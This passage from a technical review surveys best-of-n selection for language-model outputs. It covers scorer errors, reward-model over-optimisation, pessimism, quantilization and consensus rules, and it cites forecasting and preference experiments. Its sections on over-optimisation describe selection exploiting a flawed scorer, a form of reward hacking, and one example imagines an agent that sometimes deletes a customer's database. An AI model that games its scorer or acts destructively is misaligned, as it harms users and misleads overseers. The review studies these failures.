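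The assumption that a scorer's errors are independent of true quality is the less secure one. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a scorer that is exactly right about very good and very bad drafts, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on drafts within one standard deviation of average. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost every draft with a score of 8 is an ordinary one with a lucky error, because a true quality of 8 standard deviations above average is far rarer. As selection becomes stricter, expected quality approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but ordinary drafts closest to 1 need the smallest errors to score highly, so they come to dominate.) Kwa and colleagues propose that this kind of dependence explains why experiments with light-tailed reward models still find that true quality rises and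 then falls.

### Coverage and pessimism

Theory can give worst-case guarantees even when the form of the scorer's errors is unknown. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every output has a true reward between 0 and some maximum. It measures the scorer by its average squared error, ε², over outputs the model samples for the prompt. It measures success by comparing the expected true reward of the chosen output with that of some better distribution of outputs, called the comparator.

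The answer depends on coverage, which is how readily the model produces the comparator's outputs. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C, which is higher when coverage is worse. C is the ratio of an output's probability under the comparator to its probability under the model, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparator. If good answers make up 1% of the model's draws and the comparator returns only those, in the same relative proportions, C is 100.

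Their main result for best-of-n limits the shortfall to roughly

C/n + √n·ε

leaving out constants and logarithms. C/n is the cost of a pool that is too small to contain a good answer, and it shrinks with more draws. √n·ε is the cost of trusting the scorer, and it grows. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as common, so it can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of n, and the typical error by √n.

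For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The scorer could overrate one draw in sixteen by 0.2 and rate all the others perfectly. Best-of-16 then has a 64% chance of including an overrated draw, and the extra 0.2 will often be enough for that draw to win. With best-of-100, the same ε would let the scorer overrate one draw in a hundred by 0.5. A scorer that is accurate on typical outputs can therefore be far off on the ones it selects.

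The best pool size balances the two losses, but it depends on C and ε, which users seldom know for a given prompt. Even with the ideal n, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in the worst case. The lowest shortfall that any method could guarantee shrinks in proportion to ε. This gap disappears if the comparator never makes any output vastly more common than the model does. That condition holds, for example, when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator returns the right ones in the same relative proportions as the model.

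They propose a replacement that reaches the better rate, called inference-time pessimism. "Pessimism" means distrusting high scores on outputs that the model rarely produces. The user chooses a caution setting β, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the pool equals 1. That quantity is each candidate's weight.
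3. Go through the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra draw.

The method never chooses a candidate that scores below the cutoff. Above the cutoff, a candidate's probability of being chosen rises linearly with its score. A larger β lowers the cutoff and spreads the choice over more candidates. Because β controls how cautious the choice is, n can grow without weakening the guarantee.

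Huang and colleagues tested both rules on grade-school mathematics with Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, and pools of 8,192 draws. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. They used the best β for each case, which favours pessimism. The method seems useful mainly as protection when a bad scorer is combined with a very large pool.

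### A more favourable result for best-of-n

A year later, one of the same researchers coauthored a result more favorable to best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

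| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Expected true reward | Win rate against a fresh draw from the model |
| How they measure scorer error | Average squared error in the score | How often the scorer misorders two draws |
| How they measure coverage | Average probability ratio C | Comparator probability in excess of M times the model's |
| Verdict on best-of-n with the ideal n | Can fall short of the best possible | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
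| Effect of too large an n | Harmful | Harmful |

Sriraman and Block's limit on the loss again has two parts. The first is roughly n times the misordering rate, so it grows with the pool. The second is the share of the comparator's probability that n draws can't reach, which shrinks as the pool grows. In the example where good answers make up 1% of draws, the second part falls to zero once M reaches 100.

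Best-of-n looks better here largely because it is judged by win rate instead of average reward. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on a few rare outputs with very different rewards. These outputs can change an average a lot, but each counts as only one win or loss in a win rate. Suppose an agent's chosen action is slightly better than a fresh draw 99% of the time and deletes a customer's database the other 1%. Its win rate is 99%, but the customer would be much better off with single draws.

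For chat and writing, Sriraman and Block's assumptions fit practice better. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, so the order of their scores is more meaningful than the size. Best-of-n uses only the order, so multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output it picks. Evaluators of chat models also commonly report win rates. Expected reward fits better when outputs cause losses that people can add up, such as hours of overrun or lost data. This applies to anyone who uses repeated sampling to avoid extreme outputs, so they have less reason to rely on the favourable result.

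Neither guarantee is precise enough to choose n for a real prompt. In the normal model, a scorer with r = 0.5 misorders one pair in three. With five draws, n times that rate is already above 1, so the guarantee is vacuous, even though best-of-5 clearly helps in that model. Real scorers probably fall somewhere between the worst-case arrangement of errors that the bounds cover and the mild one that the normal model assumes.

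### Softer versions of best-of-n

Several rules use the scorer without always returning its favourite. In soft best-of-n, the software draws n candidates and then picks candidate i with probability

exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where s_i is its score and τ sets how strongly scores matter. This is the softmax function that models use to pick tokens, applied to whole outputs. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and as τ grows, it becomes a single random draw.

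*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed τ, the distribution of selected outputs approaches the one with the highest average score for its divergence from the model as n grows. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.5, sixteen draws guarantee a gap below 0.09 nats. At τ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 64,000 draws. It covers only scores, so it doesn't imply higher true quality if the scorer is wrong.

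Quantilization picks at random from the top fraction of candidates. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper as a safer design for powerful AI systems whose stated goals omit something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the main guarantee. The expected harm from a random pick is at most ten times that of an ordinary draw if the pick comes from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times if it comes from the top 1%. This holds for any harm, including one nobody thought to measure, because keeping only the top tenth makes each remaining output ten times as likely to be picked.

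Software can draw 100 candidates from a language model and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random. Like best-of-10, this method makes any output at most ten times as common as in a single draw. It requires ten times as many draws as best-of-10, but its pick outscores a fresh draw 94.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10.

The cap also holds as the pool grows. If a fault that inflates the score appears in one draft in 1,000, a random pick from the top-scoring tenth of 1,000 drafts returns it at most 1% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose the same rule as a remedy for over-optimisation and prove that its guarantee doesn't worsen with more draws. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where that property isn't needed.

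The five estimates for the software upgrade show how these rules differ. The 400-hour estimate scored 0.83 against 0.71 for the next best when it was a slip, and 0.92 against 0.35 when it was right. The table gives each rule's chance of returning 400. For pessimism, it gives the probabilities that the accept-or-reject step aims for.

| Selection rule | 400 is a slip | 400 is right |
|---|---|---|
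| Single draw | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Soft best-of-5, τ = 0.1 | 53% | 99% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 45% | 100% |
| Random pick from the top two | 50% | 50% |

Soft best-of-n and pessimism spread their picks across candidates when the scores are close and usually pick the top candidate when it is far ahead. This works well here because the lead is larger when the scorer is right. If the slip had scored 0.92 and the others about 0.3, both methods would have returned it almost every time. Picking at random from the top two ignores the size of the lead, so it limits the damage from an extreme error but loses half of the clear successes.

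Capping the scores can also limit extreme errors, but it affects best-of-n only if it creates ties, since it doesn't otherwise change the order. If many candidates reach the cap and the software breaks ties at random, the result resembles quantilization. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also remove real information. For instance, an agent that trades stocks would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Among other variants, regularised best-of-n penalises unusual candidates, and Majority-of-the-Bests takes a vote among the winners of many resampled pools.

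MIRI notes that quantilization does badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, and when the system applies it repeatedly. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of three steps can make a particular harmful sequence 1,000 times as common. If it draws complete three-step trajectories and picks from the top tenth of those, the sequence becomes at most 10 times as common.

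## Experiments where the right answer is known

How well a selection rule works depends on how much the draws vary and how well scorers choose among them. Researchers can't work out either from theory alone, but they can measure both on questions that have a right answer. Many use forecasts of real events, because the answer is unknown when the model makes its forecast but can be checked later.

### Ten forecasts of the same event

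The closest direct comparison of the rules comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. Its system runs an agent ten times on the same yes-or-no question about a future event. Each run searches the news separately and estimates the probability that the event will happen. The runs often disagree because one misses a key fact, starts from the wrong base rate or arrives at an unusual opinion.

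The group measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table shows two experiments on the same set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

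| Experiment | Rule | Brier score | Improvement on that experiment's single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single forecast | 0.1182 | – |
| First | Median of ten | 0.1138 | 3.7% |
| First | Mean of ten | 0.1140 | 3.6% |
| First | Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 | 3.4% |
| Second | Single forecast | 0.1199 | – |
| Second | Best-of-10, chosen by a language model | 0.1191 | 0.7% |
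| Second | A language model merges the ten | 0.1168 | 2.6% |
| Second | An agent researches the disagreements | 0.1125 | 6.2% |

The two single-forecast baselines differ by 0.0017, so comparing gains within each experiment is safer than comparing scores across them. This difference is twice the gain from best-of-10. It is also slightly larger than the agent's apparent lead over the plain mean (0.1125 against 0.1140), so the size of that lead is uncertain. The differences between the median and the two means are too small to favour any of them.

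Best-of-10 probably did poorly because its judge had nothing to check the forecasts against. The judge had to return one of the ten forecasts, so it couldn't average out their errors. The model that merged the forecasts could return a new number, but Alur and colleagues found that models merging forecasts gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

The agent listed the points on which the ten forecasts disagreed, searched for evidence on each and produced a new forecast with a confidence rating. The most accurate method used this new forecast only when the agent's confidence was high, and otherwise kept the consensus forecast, which was the mean.

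### Why a few draws give most of the benefit

Some simple algebra explains the size of these gains. For n forecasts p_i of an event with outcome o, and their mean p̄,

(1/n) Σ (p_i − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)²

The left side is the average Brier score of the separate forecasts. The first term on the right is the Brier score of their mean, and the second is the variance among them. So on any question, the mean scores at least as well as the separate forecasts do on average, and its advantage equals their variance. Bridgewater's gain of 0.0042 implies that the ten forecasts were typically about 6.5 percentage points from their mean.

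If the draws are independent, the expected gain from n draws is 1 − 1/n of the maximum possible, so five draws give 80% of it and ten give 90%. Bridgewater's results on a second set of 1,610 prediction-market questions fit this pattern. The score improved sharply between one forecast and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen.

The median has no such guarantee, but it is usually close to the mean when the draws form one cluster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested the median on 965 questions about news events, using five forecasts per question from the open model GPT-OSS-120B and from each of five retrained versions of it. For the original model, the average Brier score was 0.1861 for a single draw and 0.1788 for the median of five, a 3.9% improvement. The retrained versions were already more accurate, and the median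 improved their scores by only 1.6% to 2.3%. Retraining helped about two to three times as much as taking the median of the original model's draws.

For all five retrained versions, the median was better than single draws at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But its probabilities matched the actual frequencies slightly less well. The median would therefore be more useful to someone deciding which risks to examine first than to someone who needs accurate percentages.

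The same data show how easily a lucky baseline can mislead. For one retrained version, a single draw per question scored 0.1653, while the average score over all five draws was 0.1677. The median scored 0.1645, an improvement of 0.0008 over the lucky set but 0.0032 over the average. Luck of this kind may also explain why Bridgewater's two baselines differ.

### Errors that more draws remove, and errors that they leave

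Pooling does not remove a fault that every draw shares. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. Applying this correction to the mean of ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This improvement was larger than the one from pooling ten forecasts, and the correction needs no extra draws.

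The correction doesn't help every model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the Brier score became 1.7% worse. Anyone correcting a shared error has to measure it first for the model in use.

Yuan and colleagues mainly studied contradictions between forecasts. They had GPT-5.1, equipped with web search, forecast 1,587 questions along with related questions that another model wrote. Averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, and reduced all three kinds of contradiction they measured.

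| Contradiction | Error, one run | Error, mean of ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite don't add up to 100% | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | −76% |
| A full set of exclusive outcomes doesn't add up to 100% | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | −21% |
| A narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it | 0.0186 | 0.0086 | −53% |

The first two rows are squared errors, so they allow a rough estimate of how much of the error was random. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the random part of a squared error by 90% and leaves the part shared by all runs unchanged. The 76% fall in the first row therefore implies that about 85% of its error was random, compared with only about a quarter in the second row. An example of shared error is a model that gives each of five election candidates a 30% chance in every run. The probabilities total 150% each time, and their means over ten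 runs have the same total.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This model reduced each kind of contradiction by more than 80% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Its advantage over the ten-run mean was statistically significant for contradictions but not for the Brier score (p = 0.21).

These results are for the mean, but a median can introduce contradictions that none of the runs contain. Suppose three runs forecast a race with three candidates, and each run gives 80% to a different candidate and 10% to each of the other two. Each run's probabilities add up to 100%, and so do the means, which are about 33% per candidate. The medians are 10% each, so they add up to only 30%.

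### When the median and the mean come apart

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one forecast out of ten can shift their mean by at most ten percentage points. This limits how much a median can improve on a mean. When a model can return any number, one bad draw can shift the mean much further.

*OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. It trained a small language model to predict the numerical results of experiments, such as a machine-learning system's accuracy with given settings. The model wrote each number as a sign, a few digits and an exponent, such as 725 × 10⁻¹ for 72.5. If it picked an exponent of 1 instead of −1, the prediction became 7,250.

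The researchers drew 64 predictions per case and measured the average absolute error as a fraction of the range of true values. On real machine-learning experiments, the error was 0.23 for the mean and 0.15 for the median. They also tried returning the prediction the model gave the highest probability, which amounts to best-of-64 with the model as its own scorer. This method's error was 0.22, hardly better than the mean's. Song and colleagues think the median did better because it ignores wildly wrong samples, which can have a fairly high probability. Measuring absolute error also favours the median.

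On simpler synthetic functions, which the model had learned almost perfectly, all three rules had an error of 0.01. A median helps little if the draws contain few outliers.

Even where the mean was the worse prediction, the spread of the samples was informative. On the machine-learning experiments, their standard deviation had an average correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. A user could therefore take the median as the answer and check it when the spread is wide.

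A study of cancer trials suggests that a median can also be the wrong choice. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage trials would run to completion. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. When Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials, the model's forecast jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of them.

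Fezzi did not test a median on these runs, but its effect is easy to work out. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of completion, and the model answers 100 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest.

| Rule | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.48 |
| Median of five | 0.46 |
| Mean of five | 0.29 |
| A constant forecast of 60% | 0.24 |

The median of five is always 0 or 100, and two separate medians of five would give opposite answers 43% of the time. The mean turns the disagreement into a usable probability. The pool has two peaks, like the pool that mixed estimates for one office with estimates for ten, but here a value between the peaks is a meaningful answer.

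### Voting on answers, and why the gains shrink

For questions with a discrete answer, researchers usually take a vote. Voting over sampled reasoning began with self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022. They had a model work through the same problem many times, threw away the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. Voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

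Gains that large require answers that vary. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, adding more samples makes that answer noticeably more likely to win the vote. If the model gives it 95% of the time, a majority vote over five samples already returns it 99.9% of the time, so more votes change almost nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong. Many current models are this consistent on easy questions. On *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, the top models gave nearly identical answers each time.

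The cancer-trial forecasts show the same effect with probabilities. For every model that Fezzi tested, the typical standard deviation between runs was only about two percentage points. By the algebra above, removing that spread by averaging improves the Brier score by 0.0004, compared with the best model's score of 0.101 (Claude Opus 5.5).

Some of this steadiness may come from memorization. Most of the trials had ended before the models' training ended, and Claude could give the registry number of 69% of them from a description of the design. Repeated forecasts of events that are not in any model's training data may vary more.

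The most discouraging result for repeated runs comes from a contest to predict which crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) showed models every pair of live Kickstarter projects in both orders and ranked the projects by number of wins. They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the money raised, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance. On a set of 26 projects, they ran four of the cheaper models ten times each and added up the wins.

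| Model | One run | Ten runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Chat | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The average change was about −0.01, and every change was within the margin of error. One run of a stronger model did better than ten runs of any of these. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63.

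Csaszar and colleagues suggest that runs of one model share most of their errors, so that ten runs have an effective sample size of little more than one, but they assumed that correlation rather than measuring it. Another possible explanation is that one run already contains 650 comparisons, with each project in 50 of them, so much of the random error cancels within a single run. With only 26 projects, Llama's fall could also mean that its first run was lucky. The result is better evidence against repeating a task that already averages many judgements than against drawing five answers to a single question.

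Adding other models' outputs didn't reliably help either. On Csaszar and colleagues' main set of 30 projects, combining the three best models gave a correlation of about 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the best one alone. In Fezzi's data, the average of all four models' forecasts ranked the trials less accurately than Claude's forecasts alone. An equal-weight average can be less accurate than its best forecaster because weaker forecasts count just as much.

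### Majority-of-the-Bests

A vote ignores the scorer, and best-of-n ignores how often each answer appears. Majority-of-the-Bests, which Rakhsha and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses both. It relies on the observation that when a scorer is imperfect, best-of-n often returns a wrong answer, but the right answer may still be the one that it returns most often. If someone could run best-of-n many times on fresh pools, a vote among the winners would find that answer. The method imitates those repeated runs with a single pool:

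1. Draw n candidates and score each one.
2. Pick m candidates from the pool at random, allowing repeats, where m is smaller than n.
3. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate among those m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and return the answer that wins most often.

The repetition needs no new model outputs or scores, so it adds almost no computation. Software can even skip the random picking and calculate each candidate's chance of winning directly. If there are no ties, the candidate with the r-th lowest score in the pool wins with probability (r/n)^m − ((r−1)/n)^m.

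Both of the simpler rules fail in this invented example. A mathematics problem has the answer 72, and a model produces ten solutions. The highest-scoring solution gives 540, which is wrong. The next four give 72. The five lowest-scoring solutions all make the same mistake and give 36. The table shows how often each answer wins for different values of m.

| Answer | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
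| 540 (one solution, highest score) | 10% | 27% | **65%** |
| 72 (four solutions, next highest) | 40% | **60%** | 35% |
| 36 (five solutions, lowest scores) | **50%** | 13% | 0.1% |

With m = 1, the scores have no effect and the rule is an ordinary majority vote, which returns 36. With a large m, the top-scoring candidate is almost always in the sample, so the rule approaches best-of-n and returns 540. With m in between, it returns 72, because several candidates gave that answer and their scores were good.

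Rakhsha and colleagues compared the method with best-of-n on five benchmarks, using three language models and two reward models. The method was more accurate in 25 of the 30 combinations.

Like any vote, the method requires final answers that can match. It also uses only the order of the scores. For the software upgrade, with estimates rounded to the nearest ten, Majority-of-the-Bests with m = 3 returns 400 both when 400 was a mistake and when it was right, even though the scorer gave it a much larger lead when it was right.

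### What a known answer leaves out

Consensus rules suit these tests because each test has the same right answer for every user. Matters of taste differ from user to user. If one reader wants a blunt product review and another wants a gentle one, no single draft is the best match for both, and a more central draft may please neither.

Known-answer tests also count all variation as error. Under the Brier score, for example, variance among draws only worsens the score. But variation can be useful when drafting a wedding speech, because a scorer is more likely to find one that suits the speaker among ten drafts with different tones than among ten nearly identical ones.

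Best-of-10's poor result at Bridgewater doesn't carry over to matters of taste either. A judge of forecasts can't look up the future, so it knows little more than the forecasters did. A scorer that has a description of the user, or examples of the user's past choices, may know something that didn't influence the draws. Forecasting experiments can't show whether it can use that information well.

Even when the outcome is known, two measures of accuracy can favor different results. In the Kickstarter contest, a crowd of 346 managers ranked the 30 projects with a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual outcome, while the best of three trained investors reached 0.45. But the crowd's top five projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for that investor's top five. A fund that backs only a few projects would therefore prefer the crowd's ranking, even though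 the investor ranked the full set more accurately.

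## Experiments on open-ended text with general preference scorers

When someone asks a model for advice or a story, there is no answer key. Researchers judge such outputs by estimating what people in general would prefer, using a reward model or a prompted judge. They also need a separate measure of quality, because a scorer's mistakes don't show up in its own scores. Human ratings would be best, but rating thousands of drafts is expensive, so most experiments use another model, often a stronger one, as the final grader.

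### The first measurements of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. A smaller model then picked the best of n responses to each new prompt, and the gold model rated the pick. Because nobody had to pay human raters, the pools of responses could be as large as 60,000.

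As n grew, the gold rating of the chosen response rose and then fell. The gain over a single draw followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, log n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β differ between scorers. α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β measures how quickly the scorer's errors erode it.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that best-of-n does worse than a single draw. The table shows the curve for an invented scorer whose gain peaks at 16 draws.

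| Draws | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 16 | 100% |
| 64 | 90% |
| 256 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 4,200 | 0% |

The curve is flat near the top, so drawing 5 or 64 candidates instead of the ideal 16 loses only about a tenth of the gain. Drawing too many does serious harm only when the pool is hundreds of times larger than the ideal.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions on pools of up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger n. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Selection helped less when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the responses instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gain peaked at almost the same divergence.

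Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because in the normal model it only slows the rise in true quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection picks responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The experiment measures the gap between the small scorers and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, so real over-optimisation could begin earlier.

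### Newer scorers and more preference data

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They then tested each scorer on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the true gain at the best pool size.

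That peak gain grew in line with √log M. For the smallest scorer, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right. Under either formula, returns diminish steeply. If the square-root formula holds far beyond the tested range, achieving the same improvement again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

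The accompanying theory treats training data as a second limit on selection, alongside divergence. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, further selection can't raise the limit. The sensible pool size therefore depends on how much data trained the scorer, which users of a downloaded reward model often don't know. Aouad and colleagues could find the best n only because they had the gold ratings.

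Errors in the training labels can make performance peak at a smaller n. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 experiment in which 25% of labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, and performance fell once n exceeded 16. Combining several reward models is a common remedy, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces the problem without eliminating it.

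### One judge, two selection rules

Comparisons of consensus with best-of-n usually change both the selection rule and the measure behind it, because consensus uses a similarity measure and best-of-n uses a scorer. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by using the same judge for both. The judge, Prometheus-2-7B, rates a response from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. For best-of-n, it rated each candidate alone. For consensus, it rated each candidate against every other candidate in turn, using the other as the reference answer, and the candidate with the highest average rating was chosen.

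The researchers drew 30 candidates per prompt from five Llama models at a temperature of 0.3. They then used GPT-4o to compare each selected candidate with GPT-4's answer on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts win rates for length.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Best-of-30 | Consensus of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.4% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-2 13B | 19.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
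| Llama-2 70B | 22.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34.4% | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 42.7% | 44.3% | 46.0% |

Consensus gained about 3.6 points over greedy decoding, roughly twice as much as best-of-30 did. It also won on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, in all 30 combinations of six judges and the five models.

Best-of-30 and consensus use the same judge, but best-of-30 takes 30 ratings per prompt, while consensus compares every candidate with every other, which takes 870. Because best-of-30 gives each candidate a single whole-number grade from 1 to 5, several candidates will often tie for the top, and one mistaken rating can decide the winner. Wu and colleagues suggest that consensus did better partly because averaging smooths out such mistakes, and partly because judges are more accurate with a reference answer. Testing a version of best-of-30 that averages 29 ratings per candidate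 would show how much each explanation contributes.

The low temperature may also have limited best-of-30, since there is little to gain from choosing among similar drafts. For Llama-2 70B, both rules did better as the temperature rose, until quality dropped sharply above 1. Increasing the pool beyond about 20 drafts improved results little for either rule.

Consensus can work without a judge. When the researchers measured similarity by shared words, consensus gained 1.3 points, close to the 1.7 for best-of-30 with a judge. But when they measured it with embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, consensus did 1.4 points worse than greedy decoding. They suspect that embeddings miss small differences between drafts that say nearly the same thing.

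### How good a scorer has to be

Ichihara and colleagues tested best-of-n with five reward models ranging from almost useless to fairly good. They drew 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, as the gold standard. The table gives six of their fifteen combinations, ordered by how well the scorer's ranking matched the gold model's. A figure above 50% means consensus beat best-of-n.

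| Scorer and task | Rank correlation with the gold model | Win rate of consensus over best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 57.4% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 50.7% |
| SHP-Large, general instructions | 0.29 | 42.8% |
| OASST, general instructions | 0.39 | 36.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, general instructions | 0.62 | 13.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 6.1% |

Consensus won only with the two weakest scorers. With the weakest of all, even a random draw beat best-of-n, winning 52.7% of the time.

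The results look like the reverse of Wu's, but the two experimental setups favour different methods. Here, consensus relied on embeddings, which had done badly in Wu's test, so a better similarity measure would probably move the break-even point to a higher correlation. Grading by a reward model may also overstate best-of-n's advantage, because reward models tend to share errors. That advantage still grows as the scorer improves, as theory predicts.

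### Adding a consensus term to the score

Regularised best-of-n combines the two rules. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the candidate y with the highest value of

R(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

R is the scorer's rating of y for the prompt x, and the sum is the total similarity U between y and every candidate y′ in the pool of N. The parameter β (unrelated to the β in the over-optimisation curve) sets how much typicality counts. When β is zero, the rule is ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows without limit, it returns the central candidate.

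The four upgrade plans from the earlier example show what happens in between. Suppose a scorer gives the highest rating to plan D, which replaces the software altogether. The totals below leave out each plan's similarity to itself.

| Plan | Rating | Average similarity | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.95 | **3.20** |
| B | 0.80 | 0.47 | **1.03** | 3.13 |
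| C | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.43 |
| D | **0.90** | 0.13 | 0.97 | 1.57 |

At β = 0.5 the rule returns B, which is neither the scorer's favourite nor the central candidate. D would have won with a rating of 1.00, so the rule can choose an unusual plan if its rating is clearly higher than the others.

Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule with two language models, pools of up to 128 draws and three scorers whose rank correlation with the gold model was between 0.32 and 0.40. The rule beat both best-of-n and consensus in most settings. The best β varied from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales, so users have to tune it on examples with trusted ratings, though about ten prompts were enough.

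The benefit depends on how bad the scorer is. In the fifteen combinations that Ichihara and colleagues tested, the regularised rule won between 49.0% and 62.2% of comparisons with plain best-of-n. The win rate was highest with the weakest scorer, and the rule made no difference with the strongest.

Penalising improbable text is a less effective way to restrain best-of-n. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" mean the same, but a model can give them quite different probabilities. Models also give short texts higher probabilities, so the penalty favours short answers. In the same fifteen combinations, a version with this penalty never beat plain best-of-n, and in the worst case it won only 13.9% of comparisons.

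### How much of the available gain judges capture

Win rates show which rule is better but not how far either falls short of oracle selection. To measure that, researchers compare the chosen candidate with a random draw and with the oracle's choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) makes this comparison for best-of-4 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random draw that oracle selection would have brought.

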